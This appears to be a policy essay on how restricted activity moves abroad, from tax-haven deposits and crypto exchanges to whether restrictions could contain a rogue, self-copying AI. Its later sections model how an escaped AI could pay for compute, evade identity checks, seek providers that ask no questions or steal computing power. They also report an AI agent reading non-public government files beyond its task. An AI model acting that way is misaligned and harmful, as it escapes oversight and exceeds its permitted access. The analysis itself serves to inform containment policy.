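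Savers could easily avoid an early European rule because it was only partial. From 2005 Swiss banks had to withhold tax on interest paid to residents of the European Union, but not on interest paid to companies. The deposits that Europeans held in their own names fell sharply that year, while deposits held by companies in other financial centres rose by a similar amount. Faye and colleagues assume that Europeans still owned much of this money through shell companies.

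### Twelve treaties for each haven

Since the late 1990s, the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, had been asking havens to sign treaties on sharing bank information, and most had refused. The financial crisis then left governments with large deficits. In April 2009 the G20 group of major economies threatened uncooperative havens with economic sanctions. The OECD listed 42 of them and told each to sign at least 12 treaties. All of them agreed within five days, and by the end of the year the world's havens had signed more than 300 treaties.

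*The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) explains why these treaties were weak. A tax office could ask only about a specific taxpayer, and only if it already had well-documented grounds for suspicion. The United States made just 894 requests from 2006 to 2010, although a single Swiss bank had admitted having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. Havens could also sign treaties with each other to reach the minimum without upsetting many customers, and almost a third of the treaties they signed in 2009 were with other havens.

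France and Switzerland agreed in August 2009 to exchange information on request. Over the following months, someone secretly taped one of France's richest people and her wealth manager discussing her two undeclared Swiss accounts, worth $160 million. The manager suggested moving the money to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had such an agreement with France. The money went back to France only after the tapes became public.

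### How much money moved to other havens

To find out how common this was, Johannesen and Zucman obtained confidential data from the Bank for International Settlements, an organisation of central banks. The data showed deposits in 13 havens by the owner's country for each quarter from the end of 2003 to the middle of 2011. They compared pairs of countries that signed a treaty, such as France and Switzerland, with pairs that did not:

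*log(D<sub>ijq</sub>) = α + βS<sub>ijq</sub> + γ<sub>ij</sub> + θ<sub>q</sub> + ε<sub>ijq</sub>*

D is the amount that residents of country i hold in haven j in quarter q. S is 1 if the two have a treaty by that quarter and 0 if they don't. γ accounts for permanent features of the pair, such as distance, and θ accounts for events that affect all havens in the same quarter, such as the financial crisis. α is a constant, and ε is the error term.

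The estimated effect of a treaty, β, is −0.1156. Since e<sup>−0.1156</sup> is about 0.89, a treaty reduced deposits by about 11 percent compared with pairs without one. Companies own many of these deposits and had no reason to react. If tax evaders own half, as Johannesen and Zucman assume, the evaders' deposits fell by about 22 percent. Most of the fall came at least two quarters after signing.

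Much of the money apparently went to other havens. Each additional treaty a country signed raised its residents' deposits by about 1.2 percent in havens with which it had no treaty. Guernsey signed 19 treaties that met the OECD's standard and lost 15 percent of its deposits between 2007 and 2011, while Cyprus signed two and gained 60 percent. Total deposits in the havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion.

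Johannesen and Zucman do not calculate a leakage rate, but one version of their model implies a rough figure. Suppose French residents have 100 units in havens, 10 of them in Switzerland. A treaty with Switzerland would reduce the Swiss deposits by about 14 percent, or 1.4 units, and raise deposits in the other havens by about 1.2 percent, or 1.1 units. The leakage rate would be about 0.8. This figure is uncertain because the model gives small and large pairs of countries equal weight. When Johannesen and Zucman controlled for yearly changes in every country and every haven, they could no longer detect the shift to other havens.

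Some owners might have started to declare the money they kept abroad, which deposit data would not show. Swiss tax records offer a partial check. EU residents declared only about 10 to 20 percent of the interest they earned in Switzerland, and this share grew no faster among residents of countries that had signed a treaty.

The 12-treaty minimum gave havens a reason to sign as few treaties as possible, because havens with few treaties gained customers from those with more. Johannesen and Zucman therefore recommended a comprehensive agreement among all countries.

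### The American law and the common standard

The United States acted alone in 2010, passing the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) after whistle-blowers and leaks had revealed that many Americans were hiding money abroad. The law requires foreign banks to identify their American customers and report their accounts to the US tax authority. If a bank refuses, anyone who pays it interest or dividends from the United States must withhold 30 percent, even if the income comes from the bank's own investments. A bank that earned $100 million a year in interest and dividends from American securities would lose $30 million a year by refusing, even if it had only a few American customers.

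FATCA made it much less useful to move an account from Zurich to Singapore, because large banks in both cities invest in the United States. Americans found other ways to avoid FATCA. Research reviewed in *Cross-border tax evasion after the common reporting standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2020) found that they held fewer American shares and other securities through havens and put more money into property and art, which banks do not report. More of them also gave up their citizenship.

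Other governments wanted the same information about their own residents. The G20 endorsed automatic exchange in April 2013, and in July 2014 the OECD published the Common Reporting Standard (CRS). Under the CRS, a bank determines where each foreign customer is resident for tax and reports the account to its own tax authority. Every September that authority sends the data to the customer's home country, which no longer needs to suspect a particular person before receiving it. Countries join by signing one multilateral agreement instead of negotiating hundreds of treaties.

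The first group of countries began collecting data in January 2016 and exchanged it in September 2017. By 2025, 116 jurisdictions had started exchanging data. In 2024 they sent one another information on more than 171 million accounts worth nearly €13 trillion, according to OECD figures quoted in KoinX's *Global Crypto Reporting Framework Statistics for 2026*.

### Why most states joined

More than eight years passed between the G20's threat and the first exchange of data under the CRS. Displacement had shown why treaties between pairs of countries were inadequate, but it is less clear that this persuaded governments to agree on a common standard. Casi and colleagues attribute the OECD's discussions to FATCA.

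FATCA probably also made the standard cheaper to adopt, because banks around the world had already searched their records for American customers and could extend the search to other nationalities. They already had much of the information they needed because laws against money laundering required them to know who ultimately owned an account. A haven that joined also had less reason to fear losing customers to rivals if they had to report the same accounts.

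The United States could threaten a 30 percent tax because few large banks can do without American investments. The CRS has no such penalty, and *Rethinking the United States's Approach to Fighting Tax Evasion* proposes adding one. The OECD relies partly on published ratings, much as the Financial Action Task Force does for crypto. The OECD's latest review rated 21 jurisdictions non-compliant, according to its *International community meets in New Delhi to reflect on latest advances*.

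American economic power also let the United States stay outside the CRS. It already receives data on its own residents through FATCA, so it would gain little by joining, and no other country can put comparable pressure on American banks.

### How much wealth is still hidden

The initial effect of the CRS on deposits was about as large as that of the treaties. Casi and colleagues found that deposits in havens fell by 11.5 percent, or about $45 billion, relative to deposits in other countries after the havens passed laws to adopt the CRS.

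*Tackling tax evasion*, published in Economic Policy, reports that household deposits in havens fell by 28.5 percent after automatic exchange laws, compared with 12.5 percent for all non-bank depositors. If havens without household data followed the same pattern, households withdrew about $119 billion. The effect of these laws lasted, whereas later research found that the effect of the older treaties had weakened from 2010 onwards. *Automatic for the (tax) people* (Bénétrix, Emter and Schmitz, 2023) found that some households still moved their deposits to havens outside the system.

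Withdrawals are a poor measure of success, however, because owners can comply without moving their money. Offshore financial wealth has stayed at around 10 percent of world GDP since the early 2000s, and was about $13 trillion in 2023, but tax authorities now know about more of it. The *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* (EU Tax Observatory, 2023) estimates that automatic exchange helped reduce offshore tax evasion by a factor of about three in ten years. In its central scenario, 27 percent of offshore wealth was untaxed in 2022.

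The 27 percent depends on assumptions about how well the system works, and evidence on that varies. CRS data suggest that owners in Denmark still hide only 17 percent of their foreign financial wealth, but Denmark has a capable tax authority. *Did Automatic Exchange of Information End Bank Secrecy?*, by Boas, Collin and colleagues, estimates that the CRS covers between 38 and 93 percent of offshore wealth in the countries with the most detailed data. According to Parrinello's *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?*, havens also report about 40 percent less wealth than researchers think they hold.

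The design of the rules may explain part of the gap. In *When Bankers Become Informants*, Bomare and Collin studied leaked records from a bank on the Isle of Man. Smaller entities, instead of the bank, were responsible for reviewing and reporting 81 percent of the wealth that residents of participating countries kept there. Customers may control these entities, which then have little reason to report truthfully. Tax authorities also receive incomplete information about shell companies, and some owners moved money into property before the CRS took effect.

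### Deposits in the United States

Casi and colleagues also looked for money moving to the United States and found that deposits there rose by about $55 billion compared with deposits in other non-haven countries. The increase began when the CRS took effect in most countries and continued through 2017, when the study's data ended.

That is more than the $45 billion that left the havens, so the money cannot all have come from the measured withdrawals. Some may have come from havens outside the sample or from non-haven countries. The two estimates also use different comparison groups and start from different events, so dividing one by the other would not give a leakage rate. The timing supports displacement, but the study does not trace individual deposits.

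The United States' share of the world's offshore wealth also rose over the longer term, from 2 percent in 2001 to 10 percent in 2023, while Switzerland's fell from almost half before the financial crisis to 22 percent. But Asian centres grew too, and Hong Kong and Singapore take part in the CRS, so rising wealth in Asia probably explains much of their growth.

The United States sends some information to countries that have a reciprocal FATCA agreement with it, but American banks do not have to identify the people behind accounts held by companies. *Offshore Wealth and Uneven Transparency* (Godar and Vergara, 2026) estimates that Latin Americans keep 44 percent of their offshore wealth in the United States. Automatic exchange could cover up to 76 percent of their offshore wealth, but only 44 percent if holdings in the United States stay largely secret.

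Many poorer countries receive no data because they cannot meet the CRS's administrative and data protection requirements. Automatic exchange misses 37 percent of offshore wealth from sub-Saharan Africa and 48 percent from the Middle East and North Africa, but almost none from Europe or North America. Godar and Vergara suggest that richer countries could send data to the poorest without asking for any in return.

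### The extension to crypto

The original CRS did not cover crypto, so the OECD developed the Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework (CARF). It requires exchanges, brokers and some wallet providers to identify their customers and report their transactions. Tax authorities then exchange the data as they do for bank accounts. People who hold their own coins and trade directly with one another may have no provider to report their trades.

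CARF took effect in the first jurisdictions on January 1, 2026, but their tax authorities will not exchange data until 2027. British providers must report their 2026 data by May 31, 2027, according to Macfarlanes' *The Crypto Asset Reporting Framework (CARF)* (2026), which counts more than 50 jurisdictions committed to exchanging data that year. FinTech Global's *The CARF deadline crypto firms cannot afford to miss* puts the number at 46, based on a compliance company's count, and predicts that Singapore, Hong Kong and the United Arab Emirates will follow in 2028. Customers who want to avoid reporting could therefore use exchanges there for another year.

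The number of jurisdictions committed to CARF rose quickly, from 61 in 2024 (OECD, *Global Forum celebrates 15 years of progress and extends tax transparency*) to 75 in 2025. The 75 include "the vast majority" of crypto centres, according to Bloomberg Government's *Crypto Reporting Rules Committed to by 75 Countries, OECD Says* (2025).

Sources disagree about whether the United States plans to adopt the Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework. FinTech Global says it aims to start in 2029, but Legal 500's Swiss article *Der neue automatische Informationsaustausch (AIA)* (November 2026) says it will not adopt the framework for now and is considering bilateral arrangements. Russia and Kyrgyzstan, where Garantex and Grinex were based, are not among the 52 jurisdictions that OECD's *Jurisdictions committed to implement the Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework* (2025) lists as due to start by 2027.

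## Whether displacement makes restrictions after an AI incident futile

The common standard on bank data took more than eight years to put into effect. A government facing a rogue AI could not wait that long for other states to agree. It would have to decide whether to restrict payments, chip rental or open weights on its own, knowing that suppliers elsewhere might carry on as before. According to the futility argument, it should not bother. The argument has four premises:

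1. The activity can move to a place that the restriction does not reach.
2. Nearly all of it will move, so the leakage rate will be close to 1.
3. It will do as much harm there as it did at home.
4. No later measure can follow it.

If all four are true, the restriction has drawbacks and no benefits. It does some good if even one is false, but perhaps too little to outweigh the drawbacks, so refuting the futility argument is not enough to show that a restriction is worthwhile.

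### An old form of argument

The economist Albert Hirschman studied two centuries of opposition to reform in *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991). He found three recurring arguments: a reform will achieve the opposite of its aim (perversity), it will change nothing (futility), or it will endanger something valuable that society has already won (jeopardy). One of his examples of the futility argument comes from the Italian theorists Gaetano Mosca and Vilfredo Pareto, who held that universal suffrage would not change who had power because a small elite rules every society.

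Hirschman objected that people often declare a reform futile too early. They treat the first sign of trouble as proof of failure and leave governments no time to learn from it. Two years after the tax treaties of 2009, the havens held about as much money as before, but the common standard that followed covered many of the gaps between those treaties.

He also noticed that the perversity and futility arguments are hard to reconcile, since a reform that makes matters worse has changed something. Critics of AI restrictions sometimes use both, predicting that users will carry on as before with foreign models and that those users will be in more danger.

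The futility argument may still be correct. Hirschman found equally stale arguments among progressives, and some measures do fail as their opponents predict. For example, when the web host Real Host went offline in 2009, spam recovered in two days.

### How the premises fare against the cases

The table compares seven cases of displacement.

| Case | Share displaced | Time to recover | Added cost | What finally limited it |
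|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garantex's customers, 2025 | Unknown | Days for the service, unknown for the volume | Unknown | Grinex closed after a theft, but other exchanges remain |
| Binance's American customers, 2019–2022 | Unknown | No interruption | A VPN or an offshore company | US prosecution |
| Bitcoin mining in China, 2021 | About 0.4 after two months, uncertain | About six months for the world total | Shipping and new sites, amount unknown | Power shortages and local rules in some countries |
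| Spam after McColo, 2008 | Possibly all of it | Three to four months | New hosts and newly infected computers, amount unknown | Unknown |
| Chinese companies renting restricted chips | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | US rule of November 2026, effect still unknown |
| Searches for pornography sites | 0.94 if both sites began equally popular, less if the rival was smaller | Within three months | Close to zero | Unknown |
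| Deposits in tax havens, 2009–2011 | About 0.8, uncertain | The total hardly fell | Unknown | Common Reporting Standard, from 2017 |

The first premise is true in all seven cases, but the sample is biased because people study displacement where they can see it, and businesses that close attract less attention. Chatex, for instance, collapsed within a day because it could not replace its Western suppliers. Whether an activity can move depends on what it needs. A rogue AI could take its weights and crypto anywhere, so high-end chips would be the hardest thing to replace. But it would need only a couple of servers, and many countries have that many to spare.

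The second premise has weaker support. Only four of the seven cases have an estimate of displacement, and among those, only spam may have returned in full. The other three estimates suggest that displacement was often large but incomplete, though they could be too high or too low.

The third premise holds better for some activities than others. Grinex was apparently smaller than Garantex and had fewer customers outside Russia, so it was probably less useful to foreign criminals. Bitcoin mining may have polluted more after it left China. For a rogue AI, the premise is close to true, because an AI can attack a computer in any country from wherever it runs. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent doing research got into an Australian government portal for health statistics and read non-public files, according to UA.News' *Artificial Intelligence Is Becoming a Threat to National Security* (2026). Australian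 rules on chip rental would not have affected that agent, because it ran on OpenAI's machines.

The fourth premise is false in most of the cases, although governments were slow. The United States sanctioned Grinex five months after the seizure of Garantex, and took about four years to make its October 2022 chip controls clearly cover rentals abroad. Private companies can act much faster. Telia, for example, disconnected McColo within hours. The premise holds for model weights that users have already downloaded, because nobody has found a way to recall them.

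Delay matters more with a rogue AI than with a crypto exchange. An exchange that survives five extra months does five more months of business, but an AI that copies itself could be running on many more machines by then.

### When a higher price stops the copies

A simple model shows how a restriction could stop a rogue AI from spreading even if most of the market moved abroad. Suppose each copy pays for its own computing and spends whatever is left on starting new copies. The number of copies then grows each day by:

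*g = (r − c) ÷ s − d*

Here r is what a copy earns in a day and c is what it pays for computing. The cost of starting another copy is s, which includes deposits and a false identity. The share of copies that providers shut down each day is d. Copies multiply only if:

*r > c + d × s*

The following numbers are invented, apart from the size of the machine. A copy of a trillion-parameter model runs on two servers with 16 chips. At $2.50 per chip per hour, it pays $960 a day. It earns $1,200 a day, a new copy costs $2,400 to start, and providers shut down 2 percent of copies daily. Growth is then:

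*(1,200 − 960) ÷ 2,400 − 0.02 = 0.08*

At 8 percent a day, the number of copies doubles about every nine days.

Now suppose a crackdown suppresses chip rental at home, and 90 percent of the lost business reappears abroad, where renting costs 20 percent more. The leakage rate is 0.9, but the AI still stops growing. Each copy now pays $1,152 a day for chips and has only $48 left, which pays for just enough new copies to replace the ones that providers shut down. Leakage is high because the other customers can afford the higher price.

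Identity checks could also reduce growth to zero, without changing the price of chips, if the need for a convincing false identity raised the cost of starting a copy from $2,400 to $12,000. Three smaller changes together would have the same effect: a price rise of 10 percent, a doubling of the starting cost and an increase in daily shutdowns from 2 to 3 percent.

A restriction that only slows growth in the number of AI copies can still give governments time. At 8 percent a day, one copy would become about 100,000 in five months, the time it took to sanction Grinex. That many copies would need 1.6 million chips, so a chip shortage would probably stop the growth before then. If the price of computing rose by 17.5 percent, growth would fall to 1 percent a day, and one copy would become four or five in the same period.

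These results depend heavily on what a copy can earn. None of the agents in the 2026 incidents is known to have covered its own computing costs, so copies might earn too little to multiply at all. But a copy that earned $5,000 a day could keep multiplying until computing cost more than five times as much. More capable models might earn more, while thousands of copies competing for the same work would each earn less.

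How much a crackdown would raise prices is also uncertain. The added-cost column has the most gaps in the table above because researchers have mostly measured how much activity moved, not what customers paid afterwards. Computing may also become cheaper as chips improve, and a restriction that once stopped the growth might then no longer do so.

This method fails almost completely if an AI steals its computing power, because c is then zero. With the other numbers unchanged, the owners of the machines would have to find and remove half of all copies every day to stop the growth. A rich human accomplice could also pay for copies that earn nothing.

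### When one copy is enough

The model counts copies, which makes sense for harms that grow with the number of copies, such as fraud or spam. But other harms need only one copy, such as publishing a dangerous hacking tool or helping someone build a weapon, and a government that kept the number of copies at one would achieve little against them.

Refusals by most chip providers would not reliably stop a single copy of a rogue AI. Suppose 99 percent of providers would turn it away and it applies to 200 of them at random. The chance that all 200 refuse is 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 13 percent, so it would have about an 87 percent chance of finding a willing provider.

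An AI is less likely to find a new provider if providers report suspicious customers. If one refusal in 20 led to the AI being caught, it would find a willing provider first only about 17 percent of the time, however many it tried. This assumes the AI chooses providers at random, but a clever AI would look for ones known for asking no questions, as criminals do when they choose a web host.

Displacement can also make the remaining activity harder to see. After China's mining ban, for example, many miners apparently stayed and used foreign internet addresses to hide. A licensed cloud company keeps customer records and responds to police requests. If an AI moves from such a company to an anonymous provider abroad, investigators may lose the best evidence of where it is.

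Restrictions can still help if ordinary customers stay with regulated companies, because those who move to anonymous providers then stand out more. Investigators would have fewer places to watch, and tracing firms did follow the money from Garantex to Grinex. This works only if the anonymous market stays small. If a restriction were so burdensome that many ordinary customers moved there too, a rogue AI would be harder to spot among them.

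### Warnings that AI development will go elsewhere

AI companies have often warned that regulation at home would help competitors abroad. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) collects many of these warnings. In submissions to the US government in 2025, OpenAI said the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030" and argued that a patchwork of state laws could weaken America's lead. Anthropic warned that American developers might have to relocate overseas, though its concern was a shortage of electricity, not safety rules. Two years earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested that the company might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act, but he withdrew the threat within days.

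These warnings combine two claims. One is that developers will move, which is displacement. The other is that foreign rivals will keep working while American companies wait, which isn't displacement because those rivals would have done the work anyway. Suppose American companies do 100 units of risky development and Chinese companies do 500. A US ban stops the 100 units, but 10 of them reappear in China. The leakage rate is only 0.1, yet the world total falls by just 15 percent, from 600 to 510. A unilateral restriction can therefore have a low leakage rate and still leave most of the risky development in place.

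Abiri, a law professor, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for giving up safety rules to win the AI race. He argues that this makes sense only if a lead in AI lasts, rules slow a country down, and winning without them makes the country safer. He disputes all three assumptions. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 percent to 2 percent in 13 months, so a country that gives up its rules may gain a lead of only a few months. Well-designed rules can also help innovation, and a country that deregulates will face the resulting dangers itself.

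His point about short leads is persuasive, but it also weakens the case for a country acting alone. If a dangerous ability spreads to other countries within months, a ban in one country delays the danger only by months. The evidence that rules do little economic harm comes largely from environmental regulation, much of which concerns factories. A software company can move more easily than a factory, although an AI company also needs data centres.

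Abiri finds a similar fear of falling behind in China. Its draft rules for generative AI would have required companies to get a licence in advance, but the final version of July 2023 dropped the general requirement. China still required security assessments and made companies register their algorithms. Each country was treating the other's progress as a reason to relax its own rules, and a common rule would address that problem more directly than a unilateral one.

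### The case against identity checks

In its November 2026 article on KYC rules for AI, the Cato Institute objects instead that such checks would catch honest people and miss criminals. It cites the example of American banks, whose reporting duties cost $59 billion in a single year and produced 28 million reports, but led to only 275 investigations by the tax authority.

That works out at about $215 million per investigation, which would be a terrible return if the tax authority's investigations were the only benefit. But police and other agencies also use the reports, and some criminals may avoid banks because of them. Banks' customer records also made it easier to introduce the automatic exchange of tax data. The figures are good evidence that mass reporting is expensive, but they don't show that identity checks are useless.

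Cato's strongest evidence that people will evade restrictions comes from banking. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so people who want to avoid attention split their money into smaller deposits, even though Congress made this a crime. Cato expects AI users to spread their work over several accounts and providers, or to run open-weight models on their own hardware, and thinks this would be even cheaper and harder to detect than splitting deposits. It also warns that security researchers who don't want the government to see their questions may move to foreign tools that no American laboratory can monitor.

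The cost of evasion depends on the check. A customer can open a hundred accounts if each needs only a new email address. Requiring a new verified identity for each account makes splitting the work expensive, and in the model above this raises the cost of starting every copy. Customers could realistically avoid the checks by running a small model at home, but not a trillion-parameter one. Cato's objections are therefore more convincing against checks on what people ask an AI than against checks on who rents large amounts of computing power.

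### What governments did after the incidents of 2026

The Hugging Face intrusion and the disclosures that followed set off a rush of lawsuits, investigations and new rules, according to Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response*. ITWeb's *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* reports that California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI and joined more than 20 other state attorneys general in asking Congress to regulate large AI models.

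A government that fears displacement can drop its restrictions, extend them to conduct abroad, or seek common rules with other states. By early December 2026, governments had done all three, though not all of these cases concerned rogue AI.

President Trump rejected new federal rules for AI developers in September and instead signed a voluntary accord, which he called "morally binding", with leading AI companies. When an interviewer asked him that week about opposition to data centres, he replied that companies would otherwise build them overseas, according to ASPI's *Trump backs AI self-policing as Australia moves to mandate incident reports* (2026). His reply applies the futility argument to data centre construction.

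The companies in the accord have since agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026 and to have minimum internal controls in place a month later, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The controls are meant to keep models from entering other systems in unexpected ways. The accord has no legal force, so its success depends on voluntary compliance by companies that compete with one another.

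The US chip rule of November 2026 was the clearest extension of one state's rules abroad, but it targets Chinese companies, not rogue AI. Australia is attempting a smaller extension that does concern rogue AI. OpenAI did not tell the Australian government about the June intrusion until September. The government now wants AI companies to report such incidents to the victim and to the country's cyber intelligence agency, and mandatory reporting was among 18 recommendations it published on November 10. Because OpenAI is American, the duty would be an extraterritorial rule. If it applied whenever an incident affected an Australian organisation, OpenAI could not avoid it by moving its offices.

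Measures against China work differently from measures against rogue AI, although both involve chips and advanced models. The chip rule and the additions to the US trade blacklist depend on who the customer is, which a rogue AI could disguise. China's draft export rules are mainly meant to keep control of Chinese technology. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has connected the two problems by arguing that an American lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But a lead over China would not help if the rogue AI came from an American laboratory.

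The measures that address rogue AI, such as audits and incident reports, apply to developers. They may prevent an escape or reveal it sooner, but they would not stop an escaped AI from renting two servers. The 2026 incidents did not require restrictions on renting servers, because the developers could still switch off the agents. The incidents therefore led to little action on these restrictions, which displacement threatens most.

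### The US–China dialogue

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Neither quoted passage includes a restriction or a duty to shut anything down.

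A warning channel between the United States and China could still help if an AI moved to servers abroad. If an AI escaped from an American laboratory and rented servers in China, Beijing could order the Chinese provider to act, but the United States could not. The warning would have to be quick and specific, and China would have to believe it. As of mid-November, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

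Before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on November 19, Bessent said the US and China expected to exchange pre-release testing methods for advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared tests could be a first step towards common rules, since two states would struggle to enforce the same limit if they measured it differently.

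The main result Bessent reported after the talks was an agreement between the two leaders on military AI, that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. China's summary promised more cooperation on AI in general terms.

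Trump's position on common rules is unclear. On the day of the meeting, he told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*. But he also said that he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He may accept an agreement between two governments but not an international regulator, though he has not clearly said so.

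Measures against China may also hinder cooperation on rogue AI. The chip rule came out three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. A Chinese official warned by the United States about servers in Shanghai might suspect that the Americans are trying to find out which chips are there.

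### Prospects in the new Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. A bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats need four Republicans to pass most laws. Overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of each house, which means about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

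The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. It would require developers to report incidents and undergo independent audits, according to Crowell & Moring. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting the bill in November and might proceed without Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced it. Losing him could make Republican votes harder to find.

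Displacement would be a minor problem for a law on audits and shutdown powers, because the large American developers cannot easily move their staff and data centres abroad or give up their American customers. Supporters of such a law could therefore start in the United States. Displacement would be a greater problem for the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency existed. Foreign developers could continue during the pause, so supporters of the ban would need a plan for other countries.

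Chip restrictions have better prospects, because the Republican speaker of the House and the Democratic leader both support adding some to the annual defence bill. Congress may therefore act on China, where the parties already agree, before it acts on rogue AI.

### A bank failure that led to common rules

States have sometimes responded to a shock by coordinating. On June 26, 1974, German authorities closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a bank in Cologne that had lost heavily on currency trades. Other banks had already paid it German marks that day and were waiting for dollars in New York, where it was still morning. The New York bank that handled Herstatt's dollar payments stopped them, and the other banks never got their dollars. The losses showed that a failure in one country could quickly hurt banks in others.

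The central bank governors of the Group of Ten rich countries created what became the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision at the end of 1974. It first met in February 1975. Its first agreement, completed later that year, divided the supervision of banks' foreign offices between their home and host countries. It was meant to prevent any office from escaping supervision altogether, and offshore crypto exchanges pose the same basic problem.

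The committee took much longer to agree on how much capital banks must hold to absorb losses. American banks complained that stricter requirements at home would help foreign competitors, especially Japanese banks, which could lend with less capital. Congress kept the idea despite this displacement argument, and in 1983 it told US regulators to press other countries for stronger standards as well. The United States and Britain proposed a joint standard in January 1987, and foreign banks had reason to fear that the two countries would apply it to them in New York and London. The committee adopted a common minimum in 1988, and countries had until the end of 1992 to phase it in.

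Coordination began within six months of the shock, but the common capital rule took 14 years. The danger that Herstatt had exposed lasted even longer, because CLS, a service that completes both sides of a currency trade at the same time, did not open until 2002.

The United States and China agreed to discuss AI about two months after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, so they moved faster than the central banks did in 1974. But the central bankers already met regularly in Basel, their countries were mostly allies, and their banks had lost money in the same failure. China has not reported a comparable loss from the American incidents, and both governments are still tightening controls on AI technology.
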